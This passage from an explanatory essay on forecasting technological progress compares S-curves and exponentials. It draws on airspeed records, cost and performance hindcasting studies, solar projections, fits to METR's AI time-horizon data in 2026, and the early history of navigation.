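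Electricity supply poses a similar problem. A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. If the largest data centre started at one gigawatt and doubled its power use every year, after nine years it would need more electricity than the whole United States now uses. A shortage of chips is more likely to slow growth than to stop it, because manufacturers can build more factories, but each one takes years.

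Data is harder to assess because nobody knows exactly how much useful text exists, but this uncertainty barely changes when a developer would run out. The table shows how long it would take for a single year's use to exceed a given supply.

| Supply compared with current yearly use | If use doubles every year | If use triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 4.2 years |
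| 1,000 times | 10.0 years | 6.3 years |

If AI's use of text triples every year, a supply ten times as large would last only about two years longer. The same arithmetic applies to power and money, and it is the strongest reason to expect the growth of AI's inputs to slow within a decade or so.

Slower growth in inputs need not mean an equal slowdown in performance. Developers may find ways to get the same results with less computing power, and they can supplement human writing with model-generated text or with tasks that a computer can check. These methods all depend on new ideas, and the timing of a shortage of ideas is harder to predict than that of the other limits. Brooks thought breakthroughs came irregularly, but AI that can do research might make them more frequent.

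Those who expect rapid progress reply that AI has already passed some of its supposed limits. In 2017 Brooks wrote that computers able to label a photo of people playing Frisbee had "no chance" of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Chatbots now answer such questions easily. Brooks was describing the systems of the time, and a different kind of system was needed to overcome their weakness. But the example shows the risk of inferring a lasting ceiling from what current methods cannot do. Limits on money and electricity are a more reliable basis for predicting a ceiling, because a better method can reduce how much of them a developer needs but cannot make the supply grow exponentially forever.

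## Successive S-curves and the record across many technologies

Kurzweil expected a better method to take over whenever an old one reached its limits, whereas Brooks saw no law that determined when the next breakthrough would come. If new methods keep arriving, total progress can be exponential even though each method follows an S-curve. This pattern reconciles the two views of past progress, but forecasters cannot use it to predict whether the next method will arrive in time.

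### The airspeed record

The speed record for crewed aeroplanes rose through a series of S-curves for decades, then stopped. Astral Codex Ten describes three or four generations of technology, each improving until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Record (km/h) | Average rise per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Propeller | 755 | – |
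| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 | 37 |
| 1955 | F-100C Super Sabre | Turbojet | 1,323 | 35 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet | 1,822 | 499 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet and partial ramjet | 3,330 | 168 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71A | Turbojet and partial ramjet | 3,530 | 18 |

The speed of propeller aircraft levelled off first, because propeller blades lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. It took 30 years for a pilot in a piston-engined aeroplane to beat the 1939 record, and he flew only 3% faster. By then jets were four times as fast. The two Lockheed aircraft used turbojets that worked partly as ramjets at top speed, so much of the air's compression came from the aircraft's own motion.

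The 1956 airspeed record was the most abrupt. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* equates it with 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. The paper is part of a project to find clues about AI in past technologies.

Nobody has beaten the 1976 record. Astral Codex Ten tentatively suggests that ramjets reached their limit and no government or company wanted a successor enough to pay for it. Physics allowed higher speeds. The X-15, an American rocket plane, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, although it does not count towards the record because a bomber had to carry it into the air. But a faster jet would have been extremely expensive, and spy satellites could do much of the SR-71's work without risking a pilot.

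A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to propeller aircraft speeds in 1939 could have predicted their limit correctly but badly underestimated how fast later aeroplanes would fly. Extending the 1956–1965 trend in a straight line would have given a speed record of about 13,600 km/h by 2026. A better forecast in either case required knowing which engines were in development and who would pay for them.

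### What happens when S-curves multiply

Jets replaced propellers, but improvements can also multiply one another. If engineers double the efficiency of a solar panel and halve its cost per square metre, each dollar buys four times as much power. Ge and colleagues, who fitted an S-curve to AI time horizons, also prove a theorem about this case. They model progress as the product of k logistic curves:

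f(x) = σ(x - α) × σ(x - 2α) × ... × σ(x - kα)

Here x is time, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(-x)) is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The first curve has its inflection point at time α, the second at 2α and the last at kα. The theorem requires α to be at least 2, so that the inflection points are well separated.

The result follows because growth rates add when components are multiplied. If one component grows by 3% and another by 2%, their product grows by about 5%. The sum is exact for logarithmic growth rates, which are slopes on a logarithmic scale. Each component here has a rate of 1 - σ, which falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the component approaches its ceiling. The total rate therefore starts near k and falls by about 1 each time a component levels off.

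The theorem divides this process into three phases:

- **Before the components start to level off**, f is proportional to exp(kx), to within a factor of five. This is exponential growth.
- **Between the first and last inflection points**, f is roughly exp(-(α/2) × (k - x/α)²). The logarithmic growth rate is then k - x/α, which declines in a straight line towards zero.
- **After the last inflection point**, f is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can grow at most fourfold more.

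In the middle phase, the doubling time keeps getting longer, so growth is not exponential in the usual sense. Ge and colleagues call this phase exponential with a shrinking base.

Suppose a technology has four components, each of which doubles every four years until it nears its ceiling. Together they double performance about once a year. Their inflection points come in years 12, 24, 36 and 48.

| Year | Doubling time at that moment | Growth over the previous 12 years |
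|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 years | – |
| 12 | 1.2 years | 2,049-fold |
| 24 | 1.6 years | 456-fold |
| 36 | 2.6 years | 64-fold |
| 48 | 6.4 years | 9-fold |
| 60 | 31 years | 2-fold |

By year 24, half the components have passed their inflection points, but performance still doubles in well under two years. An observer with noisy data could easily mistake the first 24 years for a single exponential.

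The gradual slowdown depends on the assumption that all four components improve from the beginning, including the one that peaks in year 48. In reality, many methods contribute nothing until someone invents them. Ramjets, for example, did not exist when the Wright brothers built their first aeroplane. If instead a new method arrives every ten years, raises performance tenfold over the decade and then levels off, performance grows by an average of 26% a year. When new methods stop arriving, growth stops within about ten years, with little warning in the earlier data.

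In either version, a fixed number of S-curves cannot produce a lasting exponential, so anyone who extrapolates an exponential is implicitly predicting a continuing supply of new methods. Ge and colleagues make this point about AI, and they leave the question of whether another breakthrough is coming to experts in the field. They cannot answer it mathematically because they assume the number of components at the start.

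### The rising cost of new ideas

Economists have measured how much effort it takes to keep the supply going. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two things:

Growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues found that researchers have become less productive, so sustaining the same exponential growth rate takes more and more of them. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth rate had not increased. Bloom and colleagues calculate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the number of researchers must double that often to keep growth steady.

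Their study estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Some of a chip maker's research has nothing to do with density. Their standard for constant productivity is also demanding. It treats a rise from one million to two million components as the same achievement as a rise from one thousand to two thousand, so a team that added the same number of components every year would look less and less productive.

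That objection matters less for forecasting than it might seem. However productivity is defined, the chip industry's exponential progress required research effort to grow exponentially too, doubling roughly every ten years. Countries can sustain that growth for a long time by training more researchers and drawing on a larger share of the world's population, but they cannot sustain it forever unless machines take over much of the work. A forecaster can therefore check whether research effort is still growing, which a graph of past performance does not show.

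### Tests on cost

The case studies so far are famous ones, and both sides can find more. A fairer test is to collect many technologies and see which rule would have predicted their progress. Nagy and colleagues did this for the unit costs of their 62 technologies, which ranged from transistors to beer. They used hindcasting, which means picking a past year, fitting a rule only to the data available by then, and comparing its forecasts with what happened next.

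"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" tested six rules for forecasting costs, including Moore's law, Wright's law and a rule by Goddard in which cost depends only on the current year's production, so costs fall with scale rather than experience. Goddard's rule did worse than the others at short range but not much worse overall, which suggests that scale accounts for a good part of the fall in costs. A rule that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast badly, because it was flexible enough to fit accidents in the data. The paper dropped it from the final comparison.

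The choice among the remaining rules made little difference. Errors varied about ten times as much from one technology to another as from one rule to another. Lafond and colleagues later found little difference between Moore's and Wright's laws too. When one gave too low a cost forecast, the other usually did as well, by a similar amount, and Wright's law was only slightly more accurate.

None of the six rules was an S-curve in time, so Nagy and colleagues did not show that exponentials beat S-curves. Their solar predictions show how quickly even a reasonable forecast becomes imprecise. Using data up to 2009, they predicted that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

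Farmer and Lafond worked out why errors grow in this way. They assumed that the logarithm of cost changes by a constant amount each year plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. A bad year therefore raises all later costs, rather than being a temporary departure from a fixed line. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error is proportional to:

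τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from errors in estimating the trend, which matter more the further ahead the forecast goes. With five years of data, the typical error is about three times as large as a typical yearly shock five years ahead, and ten times as large 20 years ahead. With 16 years of data, the error 20 years ahead falls to just under seven times the typical yearly shock.

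Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years ahead. Squared errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but were about twice as large as predicted because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. Forecasts also improved as they used more past data, up to the 16 years they could test properly. This is evidence that cost trends don't usually bend quickly, because if they did, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

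For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall slightly less than predicted, which hints at levelling off. Few of the technologies had records long enough for this part of the test, so the result is only weak support for S-curves.

The exponential forecast for solar modules proved too cautious. In 2013 modules cost 82 cents per watt of capacity, and Farmer and Lafond expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year, which implies roughly 27 cents in 2024. By then Chinese factories were selling modules for about 10 cents per watt.

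Both teams' choice of technologies probably makes exponential progress look more reliable than it is. Nagy and colleagues included every technology with at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data. A technology that fails early rarely has that much data. Annual production seldom fell much in their sample, so they mostly observed technologies during growth rather than decline.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in the 1960s did not know that the cost of nuclear power would rise. For several decades, experts forecast US nuclear costs at about a third of what they turned out to be.

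Of the 53 technologies that remained, 39 were chemicals or metals. Most of the chemical records stop around 1972, because they come from a book published that year. Oil prices quadrupled soon afterwards, and many of those chemicals are made from oil or gas. The tests therefore give much more evidence about the post-war chemical boom than about what happens when a boom ends.

### Tests on performance

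Performance has followed a less regular path than cost. The marketing researchers Sood and Tellis have reported since 2005 that individual technologies often stand still for years and then improve suddenly, rather than following the smooth S-curve that management books describe. Gas-discharge lamps, which include fluorescent tubes, fell behind arc lamps and stagnated for almost 20 years. They then improved enough to retake the lead, so it would have been a mistake to treat the plateau as their limit.

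The lead among computer display technologies also changed more than once. Flat liquid-crystal displays first surpassed the older cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996. The tubes regained the lead for a few years, then lost it for good in 2001. Sony had kept investing in tubes, while Samsung backed liquid-crystal displays and became their largest maker.

That example comes from Sood, James and colleagues (2012), who compared forecasting models in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*. They tracked 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the performance of the best product on sale each year, measured by the feature that mattered most to customers, such as light per watt. They fitted each model to the earlier years and used it to predict the last five, ending in 2009.

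One of the models, Step And Wait, was their own. It predicts how long a technology's performance will stay flat and how large the next improvement will be, partly from the record of other technologies. They also included the simplest forecast, that performance would not change. The table converts the models' median errors from logarithms to approximate percentages.

| Forecast | Path it assumes | Typical error |
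|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | Long waits and sudden steps | 22% |
| No change | Flat line | 27% |
| Logistic | S-curve | 31% |
| Bass | S-curve | 32% |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 36% |
| Exponential | Steady percentage growth | 57% |

The no-change forecast beat the exponential and all three S-curves, but the test covered only five years. Incandescent lamps went nearly 20 years between improvements on average, so a five-year forecast of no change was usually right for them. The same forecast would do much worse over 20 years, or for magnetic storage, which improved about every 15 months.

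The advantage of S-curves over exponentials also depended on what information the models had. When Sood and colleagues added details such as a technology's age and the number of its competitors, the exponential's typical error fell to about 35% and the logistic's rose to about 36%. The error of Step And Wait fell to about 14%, but Sood and colleagues designed that model with this kind of data in mind, so an independent test on other technologies would be more convincing.

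The fitted doubling times gave little support for a universal rate of progress. They ranged from roughly 70 years for lamps powered by microwaves to just over one year for wireless data transfer. Magnetic storage took 28 months to double, compared with 13 months in a well-known claim about its density. Newer technologies generally improved faster than older ones, which could mean that progress is speeding up. But the oldest technologies in the sample were mostly lamps and batteries, and the newer ones mostly handled data, so the comparison partly reflects what each technology does.

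These results differ from those of the cost studies partly because the two measure different things. An industry's average cost can fall a little every year as small changes spread through its factories. The performance of the best product on sale changes only when a company launches a better one, so it rises in steps even if the research behind it advances smoothly. The sample is less skewed toward successful technologies than the cost data, since it includes commercial disappointments such as holographic memory, but it still leaves out anything that never reached the market.

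### Sudden jumps

Some steps are far larger than those in printers and lamps. AI Impacts (2015, updated until 2021) looked for such jumps in 38 trends, most of which measured performance or size rather than cost. It expressed each jump as the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same gain. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and twelve had a jump of over a century that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend.

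These proportions are too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that they thought might contain jumps. They treat the figures as a loose upper limit. Even in this sample, two-thirds of the trends had no clear jump of a century or more. Chess programs' ratings had no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition had no such jump in 2012 either, when the neural network AlexNet won a major competition, although the comparison rests on only two earlier years of results.

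The causes of the jumps matter more to a forecaster than their number. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind the largest and clearest ones. One was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, but no aeroplane could yet stay in the air for the 1,600 miles of the crossing. Years of gradual improvement showed up in the transatlantic record all at once, when range passed that threshold. A forecaster could have seen the jump coming by following the range and speed of aeroplanes, but not from the transatlantic record alone.

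Other jumps came from new science. Explosives became about four times as powerful per kilogram over roughly a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons multiplied that power by more than 2,000. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons also made explosive power cheaper, so a huge jump in performance may not appear in a graph of cost.

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, show how a technology can jump past a supposed limit. Physicists thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, or -243°C. In 1987 a new ceramic was found to superconduct above 90 kelvin, and within a year related materials had reached about 125. The theory described the older materials well, but it did not set a limit for all materials.

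A jump can also be followed by a long period without further progress. The Great Eastern, a British steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its holds and lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Egypt's pyramids raised the height record from 13 metres to 146.5, mostly within a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. In both cases an ambitious sponsor pushed the record far beyond what anyone else wanted to pay for.

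The printing press had a more lasting effect, because it changed the rate of growth as well as the level. According to AI Impacts, the number of books produced had been doubling every 104 years, but the doubling time fell to 43 years shortly after the press arrived. Over two centuries, the old rate would have increased production about fourfold and the new one about 25-fold.

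## Whether a curve can be identified before it bends

A jump as large as the first nuclear weapon is obvious as soon as it happens. A slowdown is much harder to recognise, because a logistic curve stays close to an exponential for most of the period when a forecast would be useful.

### The size of the gap

A logistic quantity N with ceiling K begins as the exponential K × exp(r(t - t0)). Dividing N by that exponential gives a simple result:

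N / (K × exp(r(t - t0))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(t - t0))) = 1 - N/K

At 5% of its ceiling, the quantity is therefore 5% below the exponential curve it first followed. The gap reaches 50% only when the quantity reaches half its ceiling. The last column of the table gives time in multiples of the quantity's original doubling time.

| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential divided by actual value | Time from the inflection point |
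|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 6.6 doubling times before |
| 5% | 1.05 | 4.2 before |
| 10% | 1.11 | 3.2 before |
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.6 before |
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 75% | 4 | 1.6 after |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2 after |

If each measurement could be wrong by a factor of two, no single measurement can reveal the bend before the curve's halfway point. Averaging many measurements helps if their errors are independent, but not if they all share the same error. The forecaster also has to estimate the original exponential from the same data, so the start of a bend can look like a slightly lower growth rate.

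Looking at growth rates is no easier. The growth rate falls by the same fraction, N/K, and each estimate of it combines the errors of two measurements. Suppose a quantity that originally doubled every year has reached a tenth of its ceiling. It now grows by about 87% a year instead of 100%. If each measurement can be 20% too high or too low, two measurements a year apart could give a growth rate anywhere from 25% to 180%.

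Even perfect data may not show where a curve will level off. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a process that grows exponentially until it reaches exactly half its ceiling and only then slows down. Up to that point, the data are identical whether the ceiling is twice the current level or a thousand times higher. Similarly, when a product spreads first among enthusiasts and then among people who behave quite differently, sales to the enthusiasts may contain no information about the rest of the market. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to such data still gets a definite ceiling, but it comes from the formula rather than the data.

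### How uncertain fitted ceilings are

Debecker and Modis (1994) fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. When the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling was less than 20%, with 90% confidence. However, the simulated growth was known to be logistic, and the data reached the inflection point. A forecaster can't tell whether real data cover half the curve without already knowing the ceiling.

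The errors also tend to be underestimates. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis warned that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as possible. To compensate, he ran several fits with different weights on the data points and kept the highest ceiling. Ten years later, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low, which he attributed to bad luck.

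When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated outbreak at successive dates, the estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the forecast date until the real one arrived. Early estimates of the ceiling also tend towards twice the current level, which is the ceiling of a logistic curve whose inflection point is now. A fit that puts the inflection point close to the present is therefore weak evidence that growth is about to slow. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound. If the process probably starts to slow sharply while the quantity is still small, they would treat the fitted ceiling as an upper bound instead.

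Knowing something else about the process, such as its growth rate, helps in estimating the ceiling. Another simulation used five noisy readings from before the inflection point of a curve whose true ceiling was 1. Over 500 trials, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. But the simulation started from the assumption that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer, and real forecasters seldom know that much.

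Researchers tested such methods on Covid-19 while the outcome was still unknown. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spain's active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. The model matched the past well, but its 95% range for the following weeks ran from a curve that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially. The estimated chance that the lockdown would bring cases to a peak was 26%, and cases did peak, around 18 April. The government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the low probability was not necessarily a mistake.

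More accurate case counts would not have solved the problem. When Castro and colleagues generated error-free data from their own model, the range of paths that fitted those data still widened rapidly. They also showed that a curve can bend without levelling off. In their model, any lockdown slows the growth in cases, but if it is too weak, cases keep growing exponentially at a lower rate. The growth described by Moore's law slowed in much the same way when its doubling time lengthened from one year to two.

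Other forecasters of the pandemic were far more confident. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 forecast that used a logistic curve and machine learning to predict a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

They found the same pattern in forecasts of oil production. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US production would peak around 1970. It did, and that peak stood until the shale boom. But he also predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters have since repeatedly put the world peak in the near future, while production has kept rising. This happened even though geologists have far more data on oil than anyone has on a new technology, and know that the amount in the ground is finite.

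### Solar power

Forecasters who expect growth to slow but cannot tell when must use their judgement to choose a date. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, repeatedly projected that solar power's growth would slow immediately. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra's well-known chart of the agency's annual outlooks. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that annual installations would stay about the same. Total capacity would still rise under such a projection, but by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage.

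The main scenario in the 2018 outlook was even more pessimistic, with annual solar installations declining steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Annual installations instead grew about 30% a year, from about 100 gigawatts in 2018 to 634 gigawatts in 2025.

The scenario can be defended as showing where existing and announced policies would lead, before governments adopted stronger ones, but those later policies can't explain the whole error. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* reports that the IEA attributed its big revision in 2022 to new policies and worries about energy security. But in *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (pv magazine, 2025), Lopez, Keiner and Breyer reviewed the outlooks published since 1993 and found that even the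 most optimistic scenarios were far too low.

The United Nations has made a similar mistake with falling birth rates. Astral Codex Ten shows that, for many countries, the UN repeatedly projected that the decline would flatten out, but it continued.

Solar installations finally fell in 2026. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA expects 547 gigawatts for the year, a drop of 14%. The main cause was a Chinese reform that made solar and wind producers sell their power on the open market, at much lower prices than before. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) also cites policy changes in the United States and Pakistan.

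Even specialists did not foresee the size of the fall. In August 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF still expected 649 gigawatts for the year, but by November it had cut its forecast to 556. Anyone who had predicted a fall every year would have been wrong 23 times before being right, because the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) counts 23 consecutive years of record renewable installations up to 2025.

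The IEA's new forecasts are flat again. Øvrebø reports that the agency expects 632 gigawatts in 2030, almost exactly the 2025 level. The agency's record is a reason to doubt this, but there is now more evidence of a limit than there was in 2018. In several large markets, grid operators are switching solar farms off more often because the grid cannot take all their power, and the power the farms sell earns less.

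### The fit to AI time horizons

The dispute over AI in 2026 began with two fits to nearly the same data. Kwa and colleagues had fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons (the length of task an AI model completes half the time) and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and dated the inflection point to 6 June 2025.

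The curve fitted by Ge and colleagues had a mean squared error of 27.4, against 339.9 for METR's exponential. The horizons are in minutes, so the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues warned that the comparison was not fair, because they had chosen their curve to minimise this error, whereas METR had minimised errors on a logarithmic scale. They also scored both curves on the same AI models used to fit them, and a logistic curve has three adjustable numbers while an exponential has two.

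The choice of scale strongly affects how much each error counts when fitting a curve. Suppose a curve predicts a horizon of 20 seconds for a model whose actual horizon is two seconds. The prediction is ten times too high, but the error is only 0.3 minutes, or 0.09 when squared. If the curve also predicts 144 minutes for a model with a 160-minute horizon, it is 10% too low, but the squared error is 256. On a linear scale, the 10% error counts nearly 3,000 times as much as the tenfold error. On a logarithmic scale, the tenfold error would count nearly 500 times as much as the 10% error.

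A fit in minutes or hours therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models, whose horizons are the least certain. METR (2026) noted that even its revised set of tests had relatively few tasks long enough to challenge these models. A statistician who works with METR estimated that people had completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions, so the lengths of the others were guesses. A logarithmic fit suits measurements like these, whose errors are roughly proportional to their size. But it gives GPT-2 as much weight as a model from 2025, so a recent slowdown would take longer to show.

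The inflection point also implies a ceiling, which on a logistic curve is twice the level at that point. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point in June 2025, seven weeks after the release of o3. METR's estimates for o3 range from 92 to 110 minutes, depending on the version of its data. The level at the inflection point was therefore about 100 minutes, and the ceiling is roughly 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

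Such a curve fits the early models very badly. To rise from about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to 100 minutes in June, it must have started with a doubling time of less than three months. Extended back to GPT-2, it gives a horizon of less than a thousandth of a second, whereas METR measured two seconds. This mistake adds almost nothing to the squared error in minutes, but it means that the curve slows from a period of extremely fast growth that never happened.

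When the paper appeared in February 2026, METR had already measured a model above the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. METR had too few long tasks to measure it precisely, so this result alone did not settle the matter, but later models did. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, and by November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the older tests are unreliable above 16 hours. These models still exceed three hours, though by how much is uncertain.

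METR's original exponential was also too low. METR (2026) reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the March 2025 paper, whereas doubling every seven months would have produced a 2.4-fold rise. The logistic was further off because it was already near its upper limit.

### Splitting AI progress in two

Ge and colleagues did not rely only on the single curve. They suspected that one source of progress had levelled off while another was taking over, as in their theorem on multiplied S-curves. The first was the base language model, which had improved with more data and computing power. The second was reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps, which developers began to train intensively with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In simpler notation, their model is:

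Time horizon = c × B × (1 + w × R)

B is the base model's ability, and R is the quality of its reasoning. Both follow logistic curves over time, and R is zero for models without reasoning. The constant c sets the overall scale, and w sets the weight of reasoning.

The fit put the inflection point for base models (B) on 21 November 2024 and for reasoning (R) on 6 June 2026, four months after the paper. After both dates, neither B nor R could more than double, so the time horizon could rise at most fourfold. The projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

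They also tried exponentials and flexible curves for the two components. The logistic version had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 512 for the flexible curves and 2,875 for the exponentials. They took this as a sign that logistic growth was more plausible within their model.

The scores are hard to interpret, however, because they partly measure the mismatch between the fitting and scoring methods. Setting w to zero turns the exponential version into a simple exponential like METR's, so with the same fitting method it could not have done worse than METR's 340. It did much worse because it was fitted to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks but scored on minutes.

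A forecast that matched METR's until July should have been impossible to tell apart from it before then, but by February time horizons were already far above both. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon gives less than three hours for February, about a quarter of what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved.

Ge and colleagues later turned the paper into a position paper for ICML, a machine learning conference, and changed its title from a question to an assertion, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. In the abstract, they repeat that the inflection point has passed and call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts, but do not address the models that had exceeded the ceiling. The failure of the fit does not refute their more cautious argument, that exponential forecasts depend on breakthroughs nobody can guarantee.

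### Four paths through the same data

A Bayesian reanalysis published in 2026, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, treated METR's tasks like exam questions, estimating each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together. It then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means exponential growth in the time horizon.

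All four curves fitted the data about equally well. The table shows when, under each curve, AI would have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person a month and tasks that take a person 125 years. Some forecasters associate the 125-year threshold with fully automated programming. Each range has a 95% probability of containing the date if the curve's shape is right.

| Growth of ability | Month-long tasks | 125-year tasks |
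|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The quadratic and power-law versions are superexponential, but their average dates for AI reaching month-long tasks are only eight to ten months earlier than the exponential's. Under the S-curve, AI never reaches such tasks, yet the data gave no strong reason to reject that curve.

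A METR researcher replied that including models back to GPT-2 would favour exponential or slightly faster growth. When those models were added to the reanalysis, the four shapes still fitted almost equally well, though none fitted the acceleration around 2024 well.

Uncertainty about the level of ability matters much less than uncertainty about the shape of the curve. The reanalysis found that horizons at 80% success were about ten times shorter for a random task than for one of typical difficulty for its length, because a few very hard tasks pull the average down. METR's researchers questioned the size of that gap. If the gap is that large, it delays the date for month-long tasks by only 11 to 20 months, because exponential growth makes up a tenfold difference in a little over three doublings.

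Better estimates of each model's horizon cannot show whether progress is exponential or S-shaped. Nguyen and Fithian did not use release dates to estimate horizons, so their method imposes no trend over time. They accept that growth has been exponential so far, but that growth is compatible with several futures.

### What a fit can rule out

Curve-fitting is better at ruling out low ceilings than at finding the real one. If the data show that the growth rate of a logistic quantity has fallen by no more than a tenth, the ceiling must be at least ten times the current level. If the data only rule out a fall of more than half, the ceiling could be as low as twice the current level.

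Ten times the current level is a little over three doublings. AI would reach that level in about 14 months at the 4.3-month doubling time that the Bayesian reanalysis estimated for its exponential version. Even very good evidence that growth has not slowed would therefore be little help in predicting AI's level in 2030. If growth can stay exponential until halfway to the ceiling, as in the example from Sandberg and colleagues, the same evidence guarantees only one more doubling.

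A failed fit can also be useful. Horizons of 12 hours ruled out an S-curve with a three-hour ceiling, but not one with a ceiling of a month or a century. Forecasts can be tested this way only if forecasters publish a dated prediction with a range. Ge and colleagues recommended checking rival models against new data as it arrives, and their own forecast was specific enough for others to check.

To estimate a high ceiling in advance, a forecaster needs information from outside the curve, such as the crop yields Griliches used to explain the limits of hybrid corn. For AI, the supply of money and electricity limits how long developers can keep increasing computing power at the current rate, but nobody knows how long a time horizon AI could eventually reach with that computing power.

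## How accurate navigation became, from the chronometer to GPS

Navigation has a much longer record than AI, and its performance has an obvious measure, the distance between a ship's estimated and actual positions. Since the 1760s, this error in mid-ocean has fallen from more than 100 kilometres to about two metres. Several methods reached their limits in that time, so the record also shows what followed each one.

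### Longitude and time

Eighteenth-century sailors could find their latitude from the height of the noon sun. For longitude they relied on dead reckoning, estimating the ship's speed and heading to work out how far it had gone since its last known position. They could not see the effect of ocean currents, and their errors accumulated daily. Royal Museums Greenwich recounts a voyage from England to Sumatra, without sight of land, on which the total error reached 25 degrees of longitude, or about 2,800 kilometres at the equator.

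According to *Solving the longitude puzzle* (Miotto and Pascali, 2025), captains usually took the precaution of sailing to the latitude of their destination and then following it east or west until they reached land. In 1741 the British commander George Anson did this to find the island of Juan Fernández, but turned west when it lay to the east. The mistake delayed him by more than three weeks, and by the time he arrived, half the crew of his ship had died of scurvy.

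A clock can solve the problem because the Earth turns at a steady 15 degrees an hour, or one minute of longitude (a sixtieth of a degree) every four seconds. A navigator who knows the local time from the sun and also knows the time at Greenwich can convert the difference into longitude. At the equator, one minute of longitude is one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres), so a clock error of four seconds puts the position off by one nautical mile, and an error of one minute puts it off by 15.

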